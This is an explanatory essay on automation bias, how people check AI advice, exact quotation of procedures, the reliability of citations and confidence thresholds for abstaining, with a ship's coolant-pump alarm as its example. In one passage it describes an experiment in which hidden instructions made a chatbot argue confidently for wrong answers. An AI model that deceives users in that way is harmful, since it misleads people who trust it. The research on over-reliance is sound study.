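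One possible reason is that both students saw the same announcements on the same screen, so whatever misled one could mislead the other. Another is diffused responsibility, in which each person does less because someone else is also on the job. Psychologists call this loss of effort social loafing. The multiplication problems may also have kept the second student too busy to help. Skitka's experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't record how often each person checked the aid.

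Cymek, Jahn and Manzey did record it in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. Their 36 participants worked in a simulated chemical plant, where an automatic system made 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes. Participants could verify each diagnosis by opening two readings. The experimenters told some of them that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count. Partners couldn't see each other's screens or talk.

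People with a partner fully checked 85 of 144 diagnoses on average, compared with 112 for people working alone. Between them, two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. Two people who each checked 85 diagnoses at random would cover about 119 between them. The actual pairs did slightly better, so the loss came from each person checking less rather than from partners skipping the same cases. If each partner had checked 112 at random, the pair would have covered about 137.

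The difference wasn't significant, but with so few pairs, the experiment could have missed a real advantage to working in pairs. The automation also never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked it, not how many faults they missed. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs as a team did no better than individuals. But when people expected feedback on their own performance, they monitored about as well as solo operators, and pairs did better than individuals.

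That comparison is good evidence for diffused responsibility, because expecting feedback changed how responsible people felt but not the information they had in common. Shared information should matter more when the evidence used for checking is wrong, as when both partners consult a broken flow sensor.

### Does the pattern hold for AI advisers?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult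 the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors in the other three cases didn't lower scores on those with sound advice, the adjusted difference in reasoning scores on the flawed cases was about 28 points.

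According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, both groups received advice from the model. The trial therefore compares bad advice with good advice, and some of the gap between the groups may come from the benefit of good advice. It can't show whether physicians did worse with flawed recommendations than they would have done with none.

Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. For example, a pump and a filter cost $110 together, and the pump costs $100 more than the filter. The filter costs $5, but many people say $10. In the first experiment, 121 people worked without AI and 238 could use a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

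| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People consulted it | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| They followed its answer, if they consulted it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| They solved the puzzle | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer on their own. The fall in the share of puzzles solved, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure of the harm. People consulted the chatbot on only about half of the puzzles, so the fall on those puzzles was probably nearer 27 points, assuming the chatbot had no effect where they didn't consult it. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77% compared with 65% for people without it. Their confidence didn't drop significantly when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

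In a second experiment with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles, but there was no reliable evidence that the time limit made them worse at telling good advice from bad. In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. Wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answers with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from handing a defined task to a tool, such as a sum to a calculator, and regard it as more than automation bias. Their data show which answers people adopted but not how carefully they thought first, so someone who read the chatbot's explanation closely and found it convincing would look the same as someone who copied the answer. The results are strong evidence of commission errors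 with chatbots, but weaker evidence of a new mental process.

The chatbot in these trials was wrong about half the time, as were the flawed recommendations to physicians, and nobody had a long record of good answers from either. So people didn't learn to over-rely by watching the adviser succeed, either. Presumably they brought their expectations from other experience with AI, or found the fluent explanations persuasive. The kind of complacency Parasuraman and colleagues studied might increase over-reliance over months of use with a mostly reliable assistant, but trials lasting about an hour can't test that.

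### Rejected advice and scarce attention

People in the Wharton experiments also often relied on the chatbot too little. When it was right, they could have solved every puzzle by asking it and copying the answer, but they solved only 71%. That shortfall of 29 points is about twice the 14 points they lost when it was wrong. In the second experiment, people who consulted the chatbot without a time limit rejected about a fifth of its correct answers.

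Across good and bad advice combined, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, while people without it solved 46%. If people behaved the same way regardless of the chatbot's accuracy, having it would help on average as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. That calculation counts all errors equally, but with a coolant pump some errors are more serious than others.

Professional operators reject automation too. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Bainbridge also cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

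Ephrath's result supports the broader argument that some apparent complacency is a sensible use of scarce attention. An operator who watches a dependable system as closely as a poor one must neglect something else. Even an operator with the best possible strategy will sometimes look away and miss a failure, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To show complacency, researchers need to know how often the operator checked the system and how often checking would have been worth the effort.

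Social loafing can be sensible in the same way. With the same costs as in the pump example (c = 2 and L = 100), the break-even reliability for an operator working alone is 98%. If a partner will catch a share s of the errors, a further check is worth making only when

(1 − p)(1 − s)L > c.

If a partner checks 78% of diagnoses (s = 0.78), as Cymek and colleagues' solo operators did, the break-even reliability falls to about 91%. The operator could then reasonably leave advice that is 95% reliable unchecked. But if the partner reasons the same way, nobody checks it. Two people who can talk could avoid this by dividing the diagnoses between them, but the study's participants had no chance to do so.

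Scarce attention doesn't excuse all of the errors in these experiments. Skitka's students could have put any attention the aid saved them into a tracking task, but those with the aid did not track significantly better than those without it, and they found the work just as difficult. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, the gauge or map that contradicted it was on the same screen, so the students could have checked it with little more than a glance.

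## When should an AI adviser quote the procedure?

An AI adviser should quote a procedure word for word when an approved text covers the situation, its entry conditions hold, and a mistake in the wording could do serious harm. Skitka's experiments showed that people don't always use correct information, even when it is on the screen. Quoting leaves the crew less to check, because the answer is the approved text itself.

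### What a paraphrase can lose

Organisations write procedures in advance because an emergency leaves little time to work out the right steps, and the people on duty may not know everything the designers knew. Astronauts on the International Space Station take theirs from the Operational Data File, which *Towards a Reliable Offline Personal AI Assistant for Long Duration Spaceflight* (Bensch, Bensch and colleagues, 2024) describes as step-by-step instructions for maintenance, experiments and emergencies. In aircraft maintenance, the wording also has regulatory force. According to *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), a mechanic who follows a paraphrase may not have complied with the approved manual.

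Suppose the ship's procedure for low flow in pump B applies when flow stays below 60% for 30 seconds, and has four steps:

1. Read pump B's motor current. If it is 3 amperes or more, stop here and go to the flow-sensor procedure.
2. Open pump A's inlet valve.
3. Start pump A and wait until its flow reaches 80%.
4. Stop pump B.

A model might summarise this as "start pump A, stop pump B and open the inlet valve". The summary reads well but drops the condition in step 1, so the crew would wear out the spare pump whenever the flow sensor broke. They would also start pump A against a closed valve and stop pump B before pump A was delivering any coolant. If the summary had kept step 1 but changed 3 amperes to 30, every crew would go on to switch pumps. Without the title and revision date, the engineer can't easily find the original to compare.

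### Keeping the model away from the text

A designer can prevent these changes by having the model choose the text and ordinary software copy it. For the pump alarm, the process could work like this:

1. Software searches the ship's library of approved procedures and finds the candidates.
2. It compares each candidate's revision with the current index, and its entry conditions with the equipment records and live readings. If no sensor can confirm a condition, it asks the crew.
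3. The model reads the procedure with numbered lines and returns the numbers of the lines that matter.
4. Software fetches those lines from the document store, with their warnings and units unchanged.
5. The display shows the quotation in its own panel, with title, revision date and step numbers. The model's comments appear elsewhere in a different style.

Many assistants search for procedures by comparing numerical representations of meaning. Bensch and colleagues warn that this method handles numbers poorly and can miss steps that depend on another procedure. An alarm usually has an identifying code, so looking up the procedure by that code would be safer where possible.

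Matt Yeung, who works on healthcare software, calls the copying step deterministic quoting. His *Deterministic Quoting* describes a system in which everything on a blue background is guaranteed to be verbatim. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) points out that this guarantee depends on keeping the quoted text out of the model altogether, and that the model may still pick a misleading passage or add invented details around it.

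*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tested line selection on hospital guidelines. For 96 questions about acute care, one model selected line numbers and software rebuilt the answers from them. These answers contained 94% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 83% when the same model copied out the relevant sentences itself. They were also more than twice as long as the copied answers. The test somewhat favoured line selection, because the researchers had built the reference answers by selecting lines.

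Three clinicians who co-wrote the paper then compared line selection with prompting the model to copy only the smallest safe set of sentences.

| Clinicians' rating | Line selection | Smallest safe set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

A sixth of the shorter answers had a major omission, even though the prompt asked for safety-critical content. In one answer about pericarditis, the model left out a protective drug that the guideline prescribes alongside the treatment. Selective quotation can therefore drop a condition, just as a paraphrase can. For a short procedure, the designer can avoid this by displaying the whole text and having the model only highlight lines. Long documents are harder. When models selected lines from national guidelines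 of about 5,000 words, they returned 223 to 441 words on average, depending on the model, for questions whose reference answers averaged 28 words.

### Can a model quote accurately by itself?

A model that recites a procedure from memory may invent part of it. Bensch and colleagues give the example of an astronaut on a spacewalk whose AI assistant has never seen the latest repair procedure. The assistant could recommend an unsuitable tool in the same confident tone it uses for correct instructions.

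Giving the model the document and asking for quotations is better, but models don't always copy correctly. DeepMind's GopherCite was an early system that answered questions with supporting quotations from web pages. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) reports that after initial training, the largest GopherCite model quoted perfectly only about 75% of the time. DeepMind therefore let the model, when quoting, produce only words that continued an exact passage from the source. Human raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported by the quotation for 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation.

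GopherCite wrote its answer first and then produced a quotation to support it. Menick and colleagues found that the system could select misleading evidence even from authoritative sources, and they warn that a claim can have supporting evidence and still be false. An adviser on procedures should instead find the approved text before the model comments on it.

Signé and colleagues repeated the comparison with three small open models. When the models wrote their own quotations, 37% to 96% were verbatim, depending on the model and the subject. A constraint like GopherCite's raised this to 98% to 100%. The few remaining errors seem to have occurred when a model merged the opening bracket with the next letter, so the constraint never switched on. Larger models may copy more accurately, but a constraint or a database lookup removes the need to rely on the model's copying.

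The constrained models copied accurately but did not always choose a good passage. On aerospace questions with four distracting passages mixed in, their quotations contained the right answer only 75% to 87% of the time. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), which describes a system that answers research questions with passages from papers, suggests that choosing passages may not need a large model. In its tests, a compact model trained only to choose passages scored better than the large language models, which could matter on a ship with limited computing power.

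### Is a citation enough?

Many assistants write the answer in their own words and attach a link. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health information, separates three questions about such links: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the reader's situation and intended action.

Most cited sources exist, though *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) puts the share of fabricated web addresses at 3% to 13%. They are less dependable as support for the claims that cite them. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split the summaries above Google's search results into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited. They found that 11.0% lacked support: the pages did not address 7.0%, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with each other on 1.4%. A typical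 summary made about 13 claims, of which one or two were unsupported. The credibility of the cited sites was largely unrelated to how faithfully the summaries reported them.

Citations are less reliable in long research reports. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The share of supported claims also fell as the models searched more, dropping from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 when the limit on tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150.

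These figures may be too harsh, because the researchers' software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, including some it may not have been intended to cover. Other tests have produced very different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites one benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another in which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. In a European Broadcasting Union study (EBU, 2025), 31% of news answers had serious sourcing problems.

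None of these systems worked from a small library of approved documents, so their error rates don't predict a ship assistant's. But those rates show that a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the answer is right.

### Do readers open the sources?

A reader can catch an unsupported claim by opening the source, but most don't. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had taken the citations at random from other people's questions. Holding the mouse over a citation showed its address, but people did this for fewer than 10% of the answers that had citations. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, though the experiment can't show whether checking lowered their trust or they checked because they already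 had doubts.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references in each system, but were mostly satisfied.

Sources can still improve reliance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people received difficult yes-or-no questions, each with a chatbot's answer. The answers varied in whether they were right and whether they came with an explanation or three links.

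| Agreement with the chatbot | No links | Links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Wrong answer, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Right answer, with explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answer, with explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |

When the chatbot gave no explanation, links to sources reduced over-reliance by 10 points and under-reliance by about 6, though people opened a source in only about 28% of those cases. But they still followed more than two-thirds of the wrong answers, and links made them more confident in their final answers even when the chatbot was wrong. The links were also unusually good, since the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

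Designers can make checking easier by showing the passage instead of linking to it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with evidence built into the answer, for example behind a dropdown button. A quoted procedure is even easier to check because the crew doesn't have to open anything.

### Choosing between quotation, summary and free reasoning

Quotation has a cost, since a full procedure takes longer to read than a summary. Let q be the probability that a summary introduces a harmful change, L the loss that follows and r the extra cost of reading the original. If the crew won't check the summary, quotation is better when

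qL > r.

With L = 100, as in the earlier examples, and r = 0.5, the adviser should quote if more than one summary in 200 would contain a harmful change. If an error would waste a minute at worst, so that L = 1, a summary is better unless it is wrong more than half the time.

The adviser can quote a procedure only if an approved text exists, and it should present the steps as instructions only if the procedure's entry conditions hold.

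| | An error is easy to undo | An error is serious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved text exists and its entry conditions hold | Summarise, with the original beside the summary | Quote exactly |
| Approved text exists but a condition is uncertain | Summarise and name the uncertain condition | Quote the entry conditions first, with the check that would settle them, then the steps |
| No approved text, or its conditions don't hold | Reason freely and label it as reasoning | Offer leads for the crew to check, or abstain |

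In *Toward an Earth-Independent System for EVA Mission Planning*, Li and Whittle (2025) propose a spacewalk assistant and make a similar distinction. They judge procedure tracking to be highly suitable for automation because it depends on documented steps. They judge troubleshooting to be less suitable because it draws on experience with problems that may not match any document.

In the pump alarm example, a wrong step could overheat the computers, an approved procedure exists, and the flow reading meets its entry condition. The assistant should therefore quote all four steps. It can print the motor current and the time of measurement beside step 1. If the current is 4.1 amperes, the procedure directs the engineer to the flow-sensor procedure, so the engineer doesn't have to trust the assistant's diagnosis. The assistant may add in its comments that the computers are no warmer than before,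 which also points to the sensor. Like its other diagnoses, that comment is only a lead to check. If the engineer later asks how often pump B has raised this alarm, a summary of the maintenance log is enough.

An AI adviser should quote the procedure when the alarm appears, before the engineer asks for it. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, a NASA report (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017), describes an American Airlines flight in 2007 on which a warning light showed that an engine valve was open. The pilots didn't consult the checklist for that warning, and the engine caught fire. They then interrupted the fire checklist several times, which delayed steps such as cutting off the engine's fuel. US investigators concluded that the delay contributed to failures in other systems.

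An electronic procedure can keep the crew's place during an interruption, but it shouldn't necessarily carry out the steps. Mosier and colleagues report that people who work through a checklist by hand stay more aware of the situation but have more work and may skip steps. Full automation is faster but encourages complacency. On the ship, the assistant could show the relevant reading beside each step and let the engineer confirm it.

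### When the quotation is exact but the advice is wrong

An exact quotation of the wrong procedure may be more dangerous than a clumsy paraphrase, because the approved wording gives it authority. Ive and colleagues' system chose one guideline before it selected any lines, so if it chose the wrong guideline, every line would be authentic but irrelevant. Clinicians judged four of its 96 answers irrelevant. Retrieval errors also occurred in trials of NealAI, an assistant for space crews. Checking the entry conditions helps only if the readings are accurate. A broken flow sensor that shows half the normal flow will satisfy the conditions of the low-flow procedure, which is why step 1 uses the motor current.

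The crew is more likely to notice that the adviser has chosen the wrong procedure if the display also shows the readings that led to the choice. Mosier and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots flew into simulated icing. Some pilots had an aid that showed where ice was building up, and others had one that told them what to do. Both aids improved performance when they were right, but wrong commands did more harm than wrong information about the ice. A quoted procedure is a list of commands, so the readings that triggered it belong above the first step.

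An outdated revision can look as convincing as the current one. Software can reject an outdated revision only if its index is current, and a ship that has missed a transmission from Earth may have an old index as well as an old procedure. Showing the date of the last update beside the revision date would at least let the crew see that it may have missed an update.

Procedures can also conflict when several systems fail together. In 2010 an engine on Qantas Flight 32 broke apart after take-off from Singapore, and debris damaged many other systems. The crew spent more than 90 minutes working through alerts on a display that listed actions for each fault, often repeating ones they had already taken. Meanwhile a fuel leak was putting the aircraft further out of balance. The crew eventually set the list aside, worked out what was still usable, and landed safely. Mosier and colleagues say the crew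 had difficulty because the display could not adapt its listed actions to the whole situation.

An adviser that quoted each Qantas procedure perfectly would have had the same problem. When two procedures call for incompatible actions, the adviser should show both, mark the conflicting steps and quote any approved order of priority. If there is no approved order, it can help the crew list what still works, as the Qantas pilots did, but it should label that help as its own reasoning. The same applies to an event that no procedure covers. If the adviser has too little evidence to reason from, it should abstain.

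## When should an AI adviser refuse to guess?

An AI adviser should refuse to guess when a wrong answer is likely enough, and harmful enough, that the crew would on average do better with no answer. Engineers call it abstention when a system could produce an answer but withholds it. A designer can compare the harm from a wrong answer with the harm from no answer to work out how confident the system should be before it answers.

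### The abstention rule

Suppose a test awards 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, answering scores on average

p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t).

This is above zero only when p > t, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds t and otherwise abstain.

If an answer is 80% likely to be right and a right answer earns 1 point, whether to answer depends on t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering loses 1.0 point on average.

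The rule is older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked it out for pattern recognition systems, which sort inputs such as images into classes. In Chow's model, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains, errors have one cost and abstaining has another, and the best system abstains whenever the expected cost of answering is higher. If a wrong answer costs L and abstaining costs k, both measured against a right answer, the system should answer only when

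(1 − p)L < k, which means p > 1 − k/L.

So t = 1 − k/L. The rule for checking advice has the same form, with the burden of a check in place of k.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, applied the rule to language models. They propose that tests state t and the penalty in the instructions to each question, so that one model can do well at every threshold by answering only when it is sure enough. (They give the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula makes it 3.)

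### Why language models guess

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". That amounts to setting t at zero, so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading scale might still put "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a falsehood. Developers who train models to do well on these tests therefore reward guessing.

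Guessing also arises earlier, when developers first train a model to imitate a very large body of text. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that after this stage, the error rate of a model with calibrated confidence on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Facts about a particular spacecraft are probably also rare in training text, and the right torque for a bolt on pump B may appear in a general model's training text only once or not at all.

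These errors are avoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know". An adviser that looks up procedures by alarm code works in nearly the same way. Their proof does not show how much of today's guessing comes from the way tests are graded, so better grading might reduce it less than they hope.

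### Fewer answers, fewer errors

Abstaining more often lowers coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, and should also lower the share of its answers that are wrong. Suppose the onboard assistant makes 100 diagnoses and its confidence in each is accurate. Its confidence is 95% in 40 of them, 80% in 20, 50% in 20 and 30% in the last 20, so seven in ten are right overall, as before.

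| Threshold t | Diagnoses given | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 80 | 64 | 16 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 5% |

Moving the threshold from 0.75 to 0.9 halves the error rate, but the crew loses 16 right diagnoses to avoid 4 wrong ones. The higher the threshold, the more right answers the system withholds for each further error it avoids. An answer with confidence equal to the threshold t has probability t of being right, so a small increase from t = 0.9 withholds nine right answers per error avoided, and a small increase from t = 0.99 withholds 99. Chow derived a general relation between the error and abstention rates. If the system's confidence is accurate, an engineer can use this relation to calculate the error rate from how often the system abstains at each threshold.

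Even with a high threshold, the crew still needs to check the diagnoses. At t = 0.9, one in twenty of the remaining diagnoses is wrong, so their reliability is 95%, below the pump example's break-even reliability of 98%.

### Setting the threshold

Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty for an error would reflect the real harm it does, but this is impractical for general tests because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The designer of a ship's assistant knows all three, at least roughly, and can set a threshold for each function. The figures below are invented.

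| Situation | Cost of abstaining (k) | Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The crew will act on the diagnosis unchecked, and has time to find the cause another way | 2 | 100 | 98% |
| The same, but the crew would notice nine mistakes in ten and undo them at a cost of 2 each | 2 | 11.8 | 83% |
| The crew will act unchecked and has no time to find the cause another way | 40 | 100 | 60% |
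| The crew will check the diagnosis before acting | 2 | 4 | 50% |

An AI adviser should need more confidence to answer when a wrong answer could do severe harm. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) give the example of a program that classifies tumours, which should be able to leave a doubtful case to an expert because a misdiagnosis can do so much damage. The adviser can answer with less confidence when the crew can undo a mistake, since the mistake then does little harm beyond the work of undoing it.

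A shortage of time also lowers the confidence threshold for answering. If the crew has two hours to spare, they can ask Earth and get a reply, so abstaining does them little harm, but ten minutes is too short for that. In an emergency, the harm from having no answer may grow as fast as the harm from a wrong one, so higher stakes don't always justify abstaining more often. If both harms double, the threshold stays the same.

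In the last row, a wrong diagnosis wastes one check and the crew still has to search for the cause, for a total cost of 4. The assistant can therefore offer a diagnosis as a lead at a much lower confidence than it would need for an instruction, provided the crew actually checks it.

### When the model's confidence is wrong

The rule compares t with the true probability that an answer is right, but a system has only an estimate of that probability. Suppose the assistant reports 90% confidence in every diagnosis but is right about 90% of electrical faults and only 50% of mechanical ones. At t = 0.75 it will answer every time. It gains an average of 0.6 points on each electrical fault and loses an average of 1.0 on each mechanical one. If the two are equally common, it loses 0.2 points per fault on average, which leaves the crew worse off than if it never offered a diagnosis.

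*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the probability estimates contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class of data and reports better results with this method on satellite and aerial images. On the ship, a designer could require a higher stated confidence for mechanical faults than for electrical ones. If the assistant's confidence in its mechanical diagnoses is unrelated to whether they are correct, as in the example, it should abstain from all of them until the designer fixes the estimates.

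Training can cause errors in a language model's confidence. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards preferred outputs. They note that models often lose calibration after that stage. A system can estimate its confidence by, for example, checking whether its repeated answers agree. Whatever the method, the designer has to compare the estimates with a record of how often the answers were right for each kind of question, and no such record exists for a fault that nobody has seen before.

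### Four reasons to abstain

Confidence is one number, and a crew that gets no answer needs to know why. The reason determines what they should do next.

| Reason | How software can detect it | What the crew needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No source | A search of the approved library finds nothing that applies | A list of what the system searched, and who on Earth might know |
| Conflicting evidence | Two sensors or documents disagree by more than a set amount | Both items side by side, with the reading that would decide between them |
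| Outside scope | The question belongs to no function that the designers tested | The right system, document or person to consult |
| Missing measurement | A reading is absent or too old | Which reading to take, and where |

Ordinary software can make most of these checks, so they still work when the model's confidence is wrong. The hardest check is whether a question is within the system's scope, because questions can be worded in any way. NealAI, the assistant for space crews, uses a filter for this. A maintenance assistant might answer a question about a drug dose confidently, and even correctly, but its confidence means very little if nobody has tested it on medicine.

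Uncertainty caused by a missing measurement is often the easiest kind to resolve. If the assistant can't tell a failing pump from a broken flow sensor because it has no reading of the motor current, it should request one instead of reporting only that its diagnosis is 50% likely to be right. A crew member could take the reading and settle the matter in two minutes.

### What should a refusal contain?

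A useful refusal includes what the system has established, what evidence would settle the question, and a safe step to take in the meantime. On its own, "I can't determine the cause" is honest, but it leaves the operator with the same problem and less time to solve it.

Suppose the alarm for pump B sounds while the link to the motor-current sensor is down. The assistant could display:

- **Known:** Flow is at half its normal level. The computers are no warmer than before. Both readings are 10 seconds old.
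- **Not known:** Whether the pump is failing or the flow sensor is broken, because there is no reading of the motor current.
- **What would settle it:** Measure the current at the pump's power panel. A reading of 3 amperes or more means going to the flow-sensor procedure.
- **Until then:** Leave pump B running, send someone to pump A and watch the computers' temperature. If there is no current reading in ten minutes, or the temperature starts to rise, switch to pump A.

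The interim step is also advice, and the crew may follow it with little thought, so engineers should approve it in advance as they would a procedure. An adviser can have good grounds to recommend an action even when it is too unsure to diagnose the fault. For example, under the figures used earlier, a crew with no time to check should switch pumps if the chance of a real failure is above 2%.

A refusal also has to be visible, since the crew may take an omission as good news. If the engineer asks about the cooling system and the assistant has no recent data on pump A, its answer should include a line such as "Pump A: no data since Tuesday".

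### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

A ship's assistant would probably run on a general-purpose model whose developer has already trained it to handle uncertainty in a certain way. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists expressing uncertainty as one of several ways to limit the harm from mistakes such as a wrong medication dose. When a model can't carry out an instruction, OpenAI wants it to say so and then attempt the rest of the request. In the February 2025 version, "Express uncertainty" is only a guideline, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Guidelines are the easiest rules to override, and the context of a conversation can be enough to override them.

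OpenAI revised the document again on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the revision adds a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarifies what a model should do about false or unsupported premises. The guidance on premises matters for abstention because some questions have no right answer. If an engineer asks which valve isolates pump C on a ship that has only pumps A and B, the adviser should say that there is no pump C.

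Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, in the version introduced in January 2026, makes calibration part of honesty, which Anthropic wants to work almost like an absolute rule. Its model, Claude, should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also counts deliberately vague answers as a breach of honesty if they are meant to placate someone or avoid controversy, and it holds that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". Claude should be open about declining a task, but it doesn't have to give a reason. On a ship, an adviser should also give the reason, because the crew needs it to decide what to do.

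Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. A model's behavior can also change between versions. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to cut unnecessary caveats and dead ends. This may suit most chatbot users, but it could also change how often an assistant built on the model abstains. A designer should therefore set thresholds for the ship's own functions and retest them whenever the underlying model changes.

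### How often do current models guess?

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses on difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer loses 1 point and the implied confidence threshold for answering is 50%. When Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company behind the benchmark, released the first results in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero.

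A year later, the leading scores were much higher. As of 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The improvement is probably larger than it looks, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but it guessed far more than Gemini 4 Carbon. The published figures are enough to estimate how each model's responses divide and how the two would compare under other penalties.

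| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Abstained or answered in part | 37% | 10% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs nothing (t = 0) | 59 | 68 |
| Score if it costs 1 (t = 0.5) | 54 | 46 |
| Score if it costs 9 (t = 0.9) | 18 | −130 |

Claude Fable 5.1 is the better model on an ordinary test, but Gemini 4 Carbon is much better for a crew that would act on the answers without checking them. Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice at any threshold above about 35%. The last row may be unfair to both models, since each might abstain more if its instructions stated the larger penalty.

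Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all its answers. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, at 4%. But its net score was outside the top three, so it can't have got more than about half of the questions right, and it left about half or more without a full answer. A designer who chose a model by its hallucination rate alone might end up with one that seldom answers.

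The benchmark measures what models can recall, but a ship's assistant would work mostly from documents and sensor readings. Its results are therefore more useful as a reason to test when each candidate model abstains on the ship's own questions than as a guide to choosing a model.

### The cost of refusing too often

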